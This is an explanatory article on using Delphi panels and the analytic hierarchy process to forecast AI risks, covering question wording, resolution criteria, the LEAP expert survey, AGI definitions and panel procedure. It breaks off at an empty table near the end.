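# Delphi and AHP methods for eliciting expert forecasts on AI risk

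## What Delphi and AHP are and what each produces

The Delphi method and the analytic hierarchy process (AHP) turn expert judgment into numbers. In a Delphi study, organisers question a panel of experts anonymously over two or more rounds, and between rounds they show the panel a summary of its answers and reasons. In AHP, each expert compares items two at a time, and a calculation converts the comparisons into weights. Both are general-purpose methods from the twentieth century that researchers now use to forecast, score and rank the harms that AI systems might cause.

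They do so mainly because data are scarce. An insurer can estimate the yearly chance of a house fire by counting past fires and dividing by the number of houses. Nobody can do the same for an AI system permanently escaping its developer's control, because there are no past cases to count. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) reviewed techniques from other dangerous industries for companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs as well as humans or better across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. They wrote that no empirical data existed on catastrophic risks from AI, by which they loosely meant harm on the scale of several million deaths or a severe breakdown of political and social order, though some data existed on the sources of those risks. Tests of a model's capabilities and records of smaller incidents therefore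 help, but somebody still has to judge how likely a dangerous capability is to lead to a catastrophe.

Norman Dalkey helped invent Delphi at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that began by advising the US Air Force. *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) divides the material that reaches a decision-maker into knowledge, which has a great deal of evidence behind it, speculation, which has little or none, and opinion, the broad area in between. Dalkey meant Delphi for opinion. He found it hard to say whether refined speculation was of any use to a decision-maker, and he placed long-range forecasting "at least within the area of opinion, and possibly worse". Forecasts of AI risk include both opinion and speculation, and a panel's final percentage doesn't show which kind it is. A forecast of how well next year's models will write malicious code can draw on measured trends, while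 an estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 has very little evidence behind it.

### Delphi's origin and its four features

The first Delphi study concerned nuclear war. The handbook *The Delphi Method* (Linstone and Turoff, 1975) describes an Air Force-sponsored project of the early 1950s that asked experts to take the viewpoint of a Soviet strategic planner, choose the best industrial targets in the United States, and estimate how many atomic bombs would cut munitions output by a set amount. RAND could in principle have built a computer model instead, but that would have required costly data collection and programs almost too large for the computers of the day, and guesses about Soviet intelligence and policy would still have dominated the result. People who model AI risk today turn to experts for much the same reason.

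RAND kept the work secret for about ten years, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*. Dalkey and his colleague Olaf Helmer then described it publicly in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (1963). They used a series of detailed questionnaires, with controlled feedback of opinions in between, to seek the most reliable consensus a group of experts could give.

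Mukherjee (2017), in *Making a risky decision without data to guide you?*, describes the experiment. The seven panel members were four economists, a specialist in the physical vulnerability of buildings and plant, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. They estimated how many 20-kiloton bombs the Soviet Union would need to reduce American munitions output to a quarter of its level at the time, and the organisers supplied production figures and the locations of targets. The first answers ran from 50 bombs to 5,000, a hundredfold range, with a median of 200. After five rounds they ran from 167 to 360, about a twofold range, and the median had risen to 276.

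The seven panellists' estimates converged, but no war ever tested them, so it is unknown whether they became more accurate. Mukherjee adds that the panellists could have talked to one another in the week between rounds, and that the group could have settled on a badly wrong number.

Anonymity, iteration, controlled feedback and a statistical summary distinguish a Delphi study from a committee or a single survey. Dalkey counted three features because he treated iteration and feedback as one. To preserve anonymity, panellists answer by questionnaire and never learn who gave which answer. Dalkey worried about dominant individuals, because the person who talks most in a meeting has a large influence on the group's opinion, and he saw very little correlation between talking and knowing. A photograph published by INFORMS, *Norman C. Dalkey oversees a Delphi Experiment*, shows participants at RAND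 working in separate cubicles.

Iteration means that the organisers ask the questions again, so a panellist who has read a good argument can change an answer without having to back down in public. Between rounds, the organisers decide what to send back to the panel as controlled feedback. Dalkey wanted this feedback to filter out "noise", by which he meant talk that serves the interests of the speakers or the group and does not help with the problem. The organisers compute the statistical summary from everyone's last answers, so every member's opinion counts towards the result. Nobody has to sign an agreed text, which removes some of the pressure to conform. Dalkey expected that a wide spread of opinion might remain at the end, so a Delphi study can finish properly without agreement, although many later users have treated agreement as the goal.

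Helmer-Hirschberg (1967; the same Olaf Helmer) described in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* how these parts work together over four questionnaires. After each one, the organisers work out the range that holds the middle half of the answers and invite anyone whose answer lies outside it to defend or reconsider that answer. The people with unusual views do most of the explaining, which efficiently brings out information that only one panellist has but may also wear down a dissenter who is right.

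### Reading a panel's answers

In a hypothetical example, a panel of seven forecasts the probability that, before the end of 2030, attackers will use an AI system to cut electricity to at least a million people for more than a day. In the first round, their estimates are 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent.

The mean is the sum of the answers divided by their number, here 13 percent. The median is the middle answer when they are sorted by size, here 5 percent. The interquartile range covers the middle half of the answers, here 2 to 20 percent (conventions for computing it differ slightly in small groups). Under Helmer's procedure, the organisers would then ask the panellists who answered 1 and 50 percent for their reasons.

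The gap between the median of 5 percent and the mean of 13 percent comes almost entirely from one person. If the panellist who answered 50 percent had answered 22, the mean would have dropped to 9 and the median would not have moved. The mean's sensitivity to one answer matters because estimates of unfamiliar quantities can differ enormously. When Dalkey's team asked students almanac questions in 1968, such as the number of telephones in Africa, answers to the same question often differed by a factor of 10,000. The median is always at least as close to the truth as half the panel, and the error of the mean is never larger than the average error of the individual answers. As Dalkey said, this is a very weak statement, since the mean and the median will both be far too low if all seven panellists are.

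Calibration is the match between a forecaster's stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 10 percent chance to each of a hundred events, about ten of them will happen. A superforecaster is a generalist whom organisers have selected for a record of accurate predictions. Koessler and Schuett advised AGI companies to bring in outside forecasters with strong records, such as the forecasting group Samotsvety. These records can only come from questions whose answers are already known, which are mostly short-term questions about ordinary events. It is uncertain how far skill on those questions carries over to forecasting catastrophes.

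### The analytic hierarchy process

Thomas Saaty, an American mathematician, developed AHP in the 1970s for decisions with competing aims. The user first arranges the problem as a hierarchy, with the goal at the top, the criteria below it and the options at the bottom. A safety team with a limited budget might put "reduce harm from AI" at the top, then criteria such as lives at stake and whether the damage can be undone, then the particular risks it could work on. For each pair of items on a level, an expert says which matters more and by how much. Saaty reasoned that people find it easier to compare two things than to divide a hundred points among ten. A calculation then turns the comparisons into priority weights, which are shares of total importance that sum to 1. It also measures how inconsistent the expert's comparisons are, for instance if they rank A above B, B above C and C above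 A. AHP does not require rounds, anonymity or a panel, and one person can complete it alone. Organisers can also combine the two methods by using pairwise comparisons as the questions in a Delphi study.

### Probability, severity and weight

Studies of AI risk report three kinds of numbers that readers easily confuse. The electricity example can illustrate all three. The answers in the table are invented.

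| Output | Question for the expert | Possible answer | What each method can supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | What is the chance that the attack happens before the end of 2030? | 5 percent | Delphi: the probability itself. AHP: only how likely it is relative to other listed events |
| Severity | If it happens, how bad will it be? | Level 4 of 5, or 200 deaths | Delphi: a level or a quantity. AHP: only how bad it is relative to other listed events |
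| Weight | How much should this risk count against the others when the team divides its budget? | 0.30 | Delphi or AHP |

These numbers can change independently. Better defences at the power companies would lower the probability of a successful attack but might not change its severity. More backup generators in hospitals would lower the severity but might not change the probability. One common definition of risk, which Koessler and Schuett quote from international standards, combines the probability of harm with its severity and does not include weight. Weight reflects what people care about. Two experts can agree on a probability of 5 percent and a severity of 200 deaths and still give the risk different weights, because one of them thinks that irreversible harms deserve most of the money.

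That disagreement differs in kind from a dispute about the 5 percent. Dalkey separated factual statements from value judgments. He left open whether there is a basic conceptual difference between them, but he was sure there is a large practical one, since value judgments tend to be much vaguer. In his accuracy experiments, which used facts the team could look up, anonymous feedback improved group estimates more often than not. This does little to support a weight, whose correct value can't be looked up.

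AHP weights are especially easy to misread because they lie between 0 and 1, like probabilities. Suppose the safety team's list has three risks, and the grid attack has a weight of 0.30. If the team adds a fourth risk that it also cares about, the first three weights must shrink so that the total is still 1, even though nothing about the power grid has changed. Probabilities of separate events don't have to sum to 1, so all four risks could be likely, or all four nearly impossible.

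When experts use AHP to compare likelihoods, the scores still show only how likely the events are relative to each other. If experts judge one event twice as likely as a second and six times as likely as a third, the scores are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent fit those scores, but so do probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 percent. The difference between these two sets is most of what matters to anyone deciding whether to release a model. To convert the scores to probabilities, the analyst needs at least one of the three probabilities from another source, such as a Delphi panel.

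Delphi, by contrast, sets no limit on what the organisers ask for, so readers can't interpret a Delphi score of 4 for AI cyberattacks unless they know the question. The questions have varied since the method's early years. RAND's first panel estimated a quantity of bombs. In 1964 Helmer and Theodore Gordon published the forecasting study that made the method known outside defence. Linstone and Turoff report that its panellists had to name the year by which a development would have a 50 percent chance of having occurred. Japan's national technology surveys, which have used Delphi at regular intervals since 1971, ask both when an innovation will arrive and how important it will be for Japanese society (Daye 2018, *Social Studies of Science*).

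### Where such judgments enter policy

The first proposals to use Delphi on catastrophic AI risk were aimed at companies. In 2023, Koessler and Schuett discussed ten techniques, starting from a leading international standard on risk assessment, and "strongly recommended" Delphi for estimating the likelihood of key risks. AHP was not among the ten. They suggested using expert panels in particular before training a model, to forecast which dangerous capabilities it might develop given its design and planned training, and before releasing it, to estimate how competitors would react. OpenAI had already done something similar for GPT-4. The professional forecasters it consulted predicted that delaying the launch would ease competitive pressure. Koessler and Schuett also noted that outside experts often need confidential information to forecast well, and that companies may not trust them with it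 even under a non-disclosure agreement.

Official guidance in the European Union now provides for expert forecasts. The European Commission released the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code's Safety and Security chapter applies to developers of the models that pose "systemic risk", who must write a safety framework before they release a model. *Overview of the Code of Practice*, on the explanatory website artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists forecasting methods among the framework's required contents. Kris Yotam's wiki also has an entry on the Code, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which copies Wikipedia and is no substitute for the legal text. It lists expert consultation as one input to risk analysis and describes a commitment to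 estimate the likelihood and severity of each systemic risk, which are the first two rows of the table above.

Under the principles in *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), signatories recognise that it is important to involve "expert or lay representatives" of civil society, universities and other affected groups when they try to understand a model's effects. This wording is broad enough that a company could plausibly honour it with a handful of interviews. A structured panel with anonymous rounds would be one of the more demanding ways to do so.

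CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports on the third meeting of the Commission's taskforce of signatories, which discussed how to estimate when AI systems could reach capability levels that could pose systemic risks. One proposal was to combine different companies' estimates into an overall industry view. However, if one company estimates when a model will first be able to plan a cyberattack and another estimates when a model will first be able to carry one out unaided, the average of their dates doesn't forecast either event.

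## Defining the event, the threshold and the date

Experts' percentages have the same problem as the companies' dates. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked one panel about two sizes of AI disaster. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave a 62 percent chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports a median expert forecast of 2 percent for an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050.

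A newspaper could describe either number as the experts' estimate of the chance of an AI disaster, yet the first is 31 times the second. Estimates differed much less between groups of forecasters. For the smaller disaster, the median superforecaster gave 70 percent and the median member of the public 35 percent. The experts' two estimates are consistent, since a disaster that kills 50 people should be far more likely than one that kills 800 million. Problems arise when someone quotes a number without its definition, or when panellists have to fill in parts of the definition themselves.

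### What a question has to fix

The question in the previous section was whether attackers will use an AI system to cut electricity to at least a million people for more than a day before the end of 2030. Each panellist would have to decide several details privately, even though the question looks precise.

| Element | What the electricity question leaves open |
|---|---|
| Event | Do ten attacks that each cut off 100,000 people count as one? |
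| Size of harm | Does "a million people" mean residents or customer accounts? |
| Causal role of AI | Is it enough that an AI system wrote the email that let the attackers in? |
| Time window | Must the outage only begin before the end of 2030, or also last its full day by then? |
| Assumed scenario | Should panellists assume that AI progress continues at its present pace? |
| Resolution criterion | Who decides whether the attackers used AI if nobody catches them? |

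A resolution criterion is the rule for deciding whether a forecast event has happened. Panellists who settle any of these six points differently will give different numbers, and the organisers may mistake the difference for a disagreement about AI. More rounds won't necessarily expose the mistake, because panellists explain why they think an attack is likely but seldom explain what they took "use an AI system" to mean.

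### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute's two figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey it launched in June 2025 and plans to run for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the panel has 339 experts, made up of computer scientists who work on AI, economists, staff of AI companies and policy researchers. The organisers looked for people policymakers would be likely to consult. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same surveys as separate groups.

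Many of the people on the organisers' lists don't take part. The expanded list of industry professionals had 1,640 names, but only 57 had completed a survey. Murphy and colleagues weight the answers so that the respondents resemble the people on the original lists, and found that this didn't change their main conclusions. Weighting can't correct for a difference that nobody recorded, for example if worried people are more willing to spend an evening on forecasts.

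Panellists receive background data and the resolution criterion with each question. They give a forecast, often with a range around it, and write down their reasons. In the first three waves the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey. The organisers also tie pay to accuracy through a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives forecasters the highest expected reward for stating what they really believe. This works for questions that resolve soon, but not for whether a tenth of humanity will have died by 2100, because the payment would come too late.

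As in a Delphi study, LEAP's experts answer by questionnaire, give reasons, and can later see how the rest of the group answered. They can also see how accurate they were as questions resolve. The main difference is that most LEAP waves consist of new questions, so panellists usually cannot revise a forecast after seeing the others' answers. The 62 percent is therefore a median of first answers. Nobody pressed the outliers to justify themselves, but an expert who knew something decisive about power grids could not tell the others before they answered.

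The Forecasting Research Institute does repeat some questions after a long gap. In 2025 it asked how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale whose maximum, 10, means a development comparable to the rise of humans. It asked again in April and May 2026, and its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. A Delphi organiser would want to know how much of this change came from reading the group's earlier answers, but that effect can't be separated from the effect of nine months of AI news.

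Despite careful drafting, so many LEAP panellists misread a question about AI in school lessons that Murphy and colleagues dropped it. Background data can also mislead. When panellists forecast what share of American work hours generative AI would assist in 2030, the organisers showed them a starting figure of 2 percent. A later version of the source gave a range with a midpoint of 4.1 percent. The median forecast of 18 percent was nine times the original figure but only about four times the revised one. It isn't clear whether the panellists meant to predict an 18 percent share or ninefold growth.

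Experts, superforecasters and the public can have similar medians even when individuals within each group are far apart. In the first three waves, differences between forecasters accounted for about half of the total variation in the forecasts, and each forecaster's own uncertainty accounted for the rest.

### Deaths, dollars and scenarios

The smaller disaster in LEAP's ninth wave is defined as one that causes at least 50 deaths or costs at least $100 billion, which equates one death with $2 billion. If an AI system crashed an airliner and killed 60 people, the event would count, but a cyberattack that cost $80 billion and killed nobody would not. On the Forecasting Research Institute's dashboard of forecasts by AI models, one threshold is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion, which equates one death with $2.2 million. The dashboard also counts cumulative harm from many incidents, whereas the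 LEAP panel forecast a single event. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* instead defined several levels of harm in a severity rubric and had a Delphi panel spread their probability over them.

The wave also produced a forecast of when the smaller disaster would happen. Both experts and superforecasters gave even odds that it would come by 2035, assuming that it happens at all. Their overall probability of a disaster by 2035 is lower than 50 percent, because it might not happen. For example, a forecaster who gives the event a 62 percent chance by 2050, and even odds of coming by 2035 if it comes at all, gives it a 31 percent chance by 2035.

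Panellists forecast the larger disaster, an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of humanity, under different assumptions about AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The table gives the median expert's probability. The Forecasting Research Institute published the slow and rapid figures with the wave's highlights, and later quoted the figures without a scenario when it launched its dashboard.

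| Assumption about AI progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08 percent | 1 percent | 2 percent |
| None | 0.3 percent | 2 percent | 5 percent |
| Rapid | 1 percent | 5 percent | 10 percent |

The institute summarised the difference between slow and rapid progress as a roughly fivefold increase in risk. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but the 2030 figures differ more than twelvefold.

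If a question doesn't specify a scenario, the answer combines an expert's beliefs about how dangerous AI would be at each speed of progress and how likely each speed is. Suppose progress must be either slow or rapid, and two experts both accept the table's 2050 figures of 1 percent for slow progress and 5 percent for rapid progress. If one expert gives rapid progress a 10 percent chance and the other gives it 60 percent, their overall probabilities of catastrophe are 1.4 percent and 3.4 percent. They disagree only about the speed of progress, so debating the danger at each speed would waste a Delphi round.

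The time window also needs care. The institute defines the event as the death of more than 10 percent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period by the end of it. A slow collapse that killed a tenth of humanity over thirty years would not count, even if AI contributed to it. Roughly 60 million people die each year in any case, or nearly 4 percent of the world's population over five years. A panellist who includes those deaths in the 10 percent is therefore forecasting a considerably smaller catastrophe than one who leaves them out.

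AI's causal role may be the hardest element to define. Assuming rapid progress, the panel's median expert gave a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 10 percent chance of an AI-related one. The Forecasting Research Institute also divided each expert's AI risk by their total risk. The median share was 67 percent under rapid progress and about 30 percent under slow progress. Some of the forecasters who gave AI a large share argued that it was becoming so entangled with every route to catastrophe that a disaster without AI was hard to imagine. Forecasters who gave it a small share regarded the other dangers as substantial in their own right. Two experts might therefore foresee the same pandemic, started by the same person with some help from a chatbot, but only one would count it as an AI catastrophe. Part of the difference between their shares would then come from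 how they classify events.

Some forecasters also expected smaller disasters to prompt governments to act before a larger one could kill a tenth of humanity. For them, a high probability of the smaller event is a reason to give the larger one a lower probability, so the 62 percent is not a milder version of the same forecast.

A government order soon tested one of the wave's resolution criteria. The median expert and the median superforecaster had both given a 50 percent chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended access by foreign nationals to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two models from the AI company Anthropic. The institute ruled that this did not count because the models had already been released. Many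 people would call the order a restriction on an AI model, and a looser question might have resolved "yes". The institute was right to keep to its wording, because forecasts can't be scored fairly if organisers can stretch the criterion afterwards. But the case also shows that a clear criterion can exclude events its readers care about.

Organisers can avoid such rulings by tying a question to a published statistic. For cybercrime, panellists forecast the losses that the FBI would report for 2031. The median expert forecast was $46 billion if AI progress was slow and $70 billion if it was rapid. However, reported losses also rise when more victims come forward, so two experts could expect the same amount of crime but forecast different losses.

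### Dates for AGI

For LEAP's eighth wave, the organisers defined AGI as a commercially available AI system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. AGI counts as having arrived once more than half of LEAP panellists agree that it exists.

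The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that this would happen before 2100. If it does, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 percent, and their median year was 2047. A heading in the Forecasting Research Institute's post summarizes this as "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", which leaves out the condition. For someone who holds exactly these median expert views, the chance of AGI by 2050 is 40 percent, half of 80, and the year with even odds overall lies somewhere between 2050 and 2065. A footnote in the same post sets a higher bar than the 90th percentile, describing AGI as a system that outperforms "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

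The experts and the superforecasters differ by only three years, but a change of wording once produced a much larger gap. In 2023 AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers, asked some questions about when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others about when they could take over every occupation. *Futures of Intelligence* (2026), a review on a personal website, reports even odds of the first by 2047. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a forum post on LEAP, puts the median for occupations 69 years later, which would be 2116.

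This seems inconsistent, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every job. A LEAP author replied to the post that people can reasonably dispute this. An expert might think, for instance, that a judge's job includes being answerable for the verdict, which no list of tasks captures. That seems very unlikely to account for 69 years. More likely, many respondents pictured something different when they read "occupations", and neither date is much evidence of what they would have said after comparing the two.

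Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts, has two questions about when AGI will arrive. On 26 July 2026, its list of AGI questions showed August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first "general AI system". Early in the year the dates had been February 2028 and July 2033, according to *Futures of Intelligence*, so the forecast for the weaker milestone had moved later and the forecast for the stronger one earlier. The July dates are about four years apart, so anyone who cites a single Metaculus date for AGI is choosing between two quite different forecasts.

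80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, argues in *Shrinking AGI timelines* that Metaculus's definition of AGI is both too strict and too loose. The definition includes robotics, which lags behind other parts of AI, so a system might do most remote office work and still not qualify. It also leaves out the ability to pursue long projects or reach new scientific insights, so a system might qualify and be unable to do most remote work. Definitions based on labour also differ. FutureSearch, which compares researchers' published timelines on its blog, counts AGI as the point when AI can do most purely cognitive labour better, faster and more cheaply than humans. A system that did every desk job superbly at three times the cost of a person would be AGI under LEAP's definition but too expensive to meet FutureSearch's. FutureSearch's definition would instead include a cheap system that could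 take over 70 percent of cognitive work and none of the rest, which LEAP's would exclude.

Differences in definition don't explain every gap between forecasts. 80,000 Hours also reports a 2022 survey in which 33 superforecasters used Metaculus's definition and gave a median chance of only 25 percent that AGI would arrive by 2048. They answered before ChatGPT appeared, which probably explains part of the gap between their forecast and Metaculus's current one, and 80,000 Hours suspects that Metaculus attracts people with an unusual interest in AI. Forecasters also disagree on narrow questions. In LEAP's eighth wave, panellists forecast when an AI model would succeed 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. The question leaves little room for interpretation,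 so most of that nine-year spread must reflect different views about AI.

### A share of votes reported as a probability

One question in LEAP's first wave was easy for both panellists and organisers to misread. The organisers described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would then choose each one as the best match for what had happened. The average expert answered 23 percent for the rapid scenario. The first version of Murphy and colleagues' report presented this predicted share of panellists as a 23 percent chance that the rapid scenario would be the closest match.

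*A major flaw* pointed out that a share of votes is different from a probability. A candidate expected to win 55 percent of the vote may well have an 80 or 90 percent chance of winning the election.

A made-up expert shows how far apart the numbers can be. She believes that rapid progress has a 20 percent chance. If it happens, she expects 90 percent of the panel to recognise it, and if it doesn't, she expects 10 percent of the panel to choose "rapid" anyway. The average share that she should expect is

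0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 10 = 26 percent.

If she instead reports the single most likely share, her answer is 10 percent. A colleague who has the same view of AI but trusts the whole panel to choose correctly would give an average of 20 percent. The same belief about AI can therefore produce answers of 10, 20 or 26 percent, depending on what an expert thinks of the other panellists and which kind of average the expert uses.

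The LEAP author who replied noted that staff posts on the forum are not official positions. The author agreed that the report should have said the scenarios were only the best match among three, but defended reading the answers as probabilities. The author argued that nobody can measure "rapid progress" objectively, and that if the panel's later judgment settles the matter, the organisers can score forecasts and reward accuracy. That is a good reason to ask about the panel's verdict, but it doesn't turn a share into a probability. After further criticism, including from a forum writer who goes by titotal, the institute changed the report. By December 2025 it described 23 percent as the share of panellists that the average expert expected to choose "rapid". Copies with the older wording still circulate.

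Some panellists may have given their own probability of rapid progress all along, and correcting the description of the question couldn't fix their answers. The AGI question in the eighth wave avoids this problem because panellists gave the probability that a majority would agree, but they still had to predict their colleagues' views as well as the technology.

The post first criticised the scenarios. Even under "slow" progress, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots could load a dishwasher in some modern homes. The critic thought this was close to AGI and feared that it would bias every answer upwards, since panellists had no lower option. The LEAP author replied that "best matching" covers anything slower, and added that other people believed the slow scenario had already come true. If readers disagree this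 much about whether "slow" describes the past or the distant future, they may imagine different worlds when they forecast catastrophes under slow progress.

The format of the answer can also matter. *A major flaw* cites a 2023 survey in which the institute asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100. People who answered with a percentage gave a median of 5 percent. Those who answered in the form "1 in X", with examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, gave a median of 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller. The LEAP author considered this a problem of measuring very low probabilities, separate from the wording of questions. The problem still affects panels on catastrophic risk, because they often have to estimate very low probabilities.

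### A test for a draft question

Before sending out a question, organisers can check whether two experts with the same beliefs about the world could answer it differently. One way is to write a few short descriptions of borderline futures, detailed enough to leave no fact in doubt, and have several colleagues decide separately whether the event has happened in each. If they disagree, the problem is the wording, because they all had the same facts.

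For the electricity question, one story might go like this. Criminals use a chatbot to translate their emails into good English. They trick an engineer into giving up a password, then shut down a regional grid with ordinary tools on the evening of 31 December 2030. The power is off for 1.2 million people until the morning of 2 January. Some colleagues will say that the attackers used AI and others that a translation hardly counts, and they may also argue about the date. A revised question could read:

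*What is the probability that a single cyberattack will begin before the end of 2030 and leave at least one million residents without electricity for 24 hours in a row, and that a government agency will publicly report before the end of 2032 that an AI system carried out part of the break-in without step-by-step human instructions? Take into account every course that AI progress might follow, weighted by how likely you think it is.*

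Under the new wording, the story resolves to "no" because the chatbot only translated. But the wording also excludes any attack that governments keep secret or never manage to explain, so its probability will be lower than that of the event the organisers first wanted to forecast. They therefore need to publish the full question next to the number.

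## Choosing the panel and running the rounds

Once the organisers of a Delphi study have settled the question, they recruit a panel and pilot the questionnaire. They then collect first answers with reasons, send feedback, collect revised answers, decide when to stop and publish what happened. Much of the research on these steps comes from medicine, where Delphi is used to agree on "core outcome sets", short lists of results that every trial of a treatment should measure. Those panellists usually rate the importance of each item from 1 to 9 and don't make forecasts. The findings therefore help to explain why people revise their answers, but can't show whether revised forecasts are more accurate.

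### Recruiting and screening

The electricity question draws on knowledge of power grids, hacking and AI, and very few people know all three well. Experts owe much of their skill to long practice. *Improving the Reliability of Judgements*, a book chapter on expert judgment, says this takes ten years or more in most cases and cites chess experts, who recognise patterns faster than novices. Chess players also find out within hours whether a plan worked, and grid engineers learn in a similar way from ordinary outages. But nobody has had ten years' practice at predicting attacks by AI systems.

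That is a reason to mix specialists with generalist forecasters. The engineer can explain how long it takes to restore power after a break-in, and the forecaster may be better at turning that into a percentage. There is also a case for including people who would suffer the harm. Sinha, Smyth and Williamson (2011), in *Using the Delphi Technique to Determine Which Outcomes to Measure*, reviewed 15 medical studies and recommended including both patients and clinicians. For AI risk, this argument is stronger when the panel scores severity or sets weights than when it estimates a probability. Hospital managers, for example, know what a day without power would do to their patients but may have no idea how likely an attack is.

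Organisers often ask panellists to rate their own expertise. These ratings are easy to collect and let people skip questions they know little about. Giving more weight to those who rate themselves highly is riskier. Bolger and Wright, in *Improving the Delphi process*, warn that a panellist's confidence may signal status rather than expertise. Self-ratings may also do little to distinguish panellists from one another. Barrios, Guilera and colleagues (2020), in *Consensus in the Delphi method*, analysed five studies of schizophrenia care in which panellists rated themselves 4 out of 5 on average. The organisers of those studies required at least a year's experience of treating patients with schizophrenia, which is easier to check. Organisers of an AI panel could ask for work history, past forecasts and financial interests, since employees of AI companies may know the most about unreleased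 models and also gain from a reassuring answer.

There is little evidence for any particular panel size. In *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023) varied the size of the group whose opinions people saw before revising a forecast. People were least likely to change their minds when the group was medium-sized, but group size had no effect on how much their forecasts improved. Members of a small panel can read and answer every argument, while a large panel can lose several members without much effect on the median. The MIT AI Risk Initiative recruited 272 experts for its study of 24 AI risks, too many for each to read everyone else's reasons on every risk.

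Organisers should also expect some people to drop out before the first round. In the studies that Barrios and colleagues analysed, 1,555 people agreed to take part, 777 completed the first round and 628 finished. At that rate, organisers who want 30 final answers need about 75 people to agree.

### The pilot and the first round

A pilot can catch problems with the questionnaire as a whole, even if each question is clear. *Impact of question order on prioritisation of outcomes* (2018), a randomised trial, showed that panellists' ratings depended on the order of the items. A panel that has just estimated the chance of human extinction might likewise answer the electricity question differently from one that has just estimated the chance of a bank failure. Organisers can give each panellist the questions in a random order, or at least try two orders in the pilot.

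When the organisers don't yet know which risks to ask about, they can use the first round to collect ideas. The five schizophrenia studies began with six open questions. Two health professionals matched the replies to a standard list of categories, and only categories that at least 5 percent of the experts had mentioned went into the second round. In the smallest panel, with 57 people, that meant at least three experts. The rule kept the questionnaire manageable, although each expert still had to judge at least 160 categories. A panel on AI risk should be more careful with such a rule, because a route to disaster that only one person has thought of may be the most useful thing for the others to read.

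When the questions ask for numbers, panellists should also give their reasons in the first round, before they see anyone else's. Otherwise, nobody can later tell which arguments an expert already knew. The organisers also need to keep the first answers unchanged, because they are the only record of what the panellists thought independently.

### Preparing the feedback

Controlled feedback can consist of individual estimates, summary statistics or arguments, according to *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015). Statistics are quicker to prepare and read than reasons. They show panellists that they are far from the median, but give them no way to judge whether the median is right. According to Barrios and colleagues, Rowe and Wright (1996) found that panellists changed their opinions less when they received reasons than when they received statistics alone. One plausible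 explanation is that people can reject a weak argument, but can judge a bare median only by the number of people behind it. If so, slower convergence is a point in favour of sending reasons.

The organisers of a mixed panel must also decide whose answers to show. *Three nested randomized controlled trials of peer-only or multiple stakeholder group feedback* (Brookes, Macefield and colleagues, 2016) tested this with patients and health professionals. Half of the participants saw only their own group's first-round scores, and half saw both groups' scores separately. The two halves revised equally often and by similar amounts. However, patients and professionals agreed on which items to keep in 74 to 94 percent of cases if they had seen both groups' scores, and in 65 to 82 percent if they had seen only their own. For an AI panel, separate medians for company staff and outside researchers would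 show any gap between them, which a combined median hides. A combined median also depends on how many people of each kind the organisers recruited.

Drawing panellists' attention to the most popular items may have very little effect. In *Optimising the Delphi survey method during core set development*, Chalmers, Coulman and colleagues (2026) showed some members of a panel on obesity surgery the five items that had received the most support in each part of the survey. Support for those items rose by 3.2 percentage points among these panellists and by 2.3 points among the others. Both groups also rated more items as critical than before, although the survey was meant to help produce a short list.

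The people who write the feedback can still steer a panel by giving one side's arguments more space or wording them better. Sinha and colleagues advised organisers not to impose their own views. One safeguard is to send panellists' reasons in their own words, edited only to shorten them and remove details that would identify the writer.

### Revisions and dropouts in a panel of seven

Suppose seven experts, A to G, answer the revised electricity question, and some change their answers after reading the feedback. The last row shows what would have happened if F and G had left after the first round and nobody else had changed their answer. All figures are percentages.

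| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | Median | Middle range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
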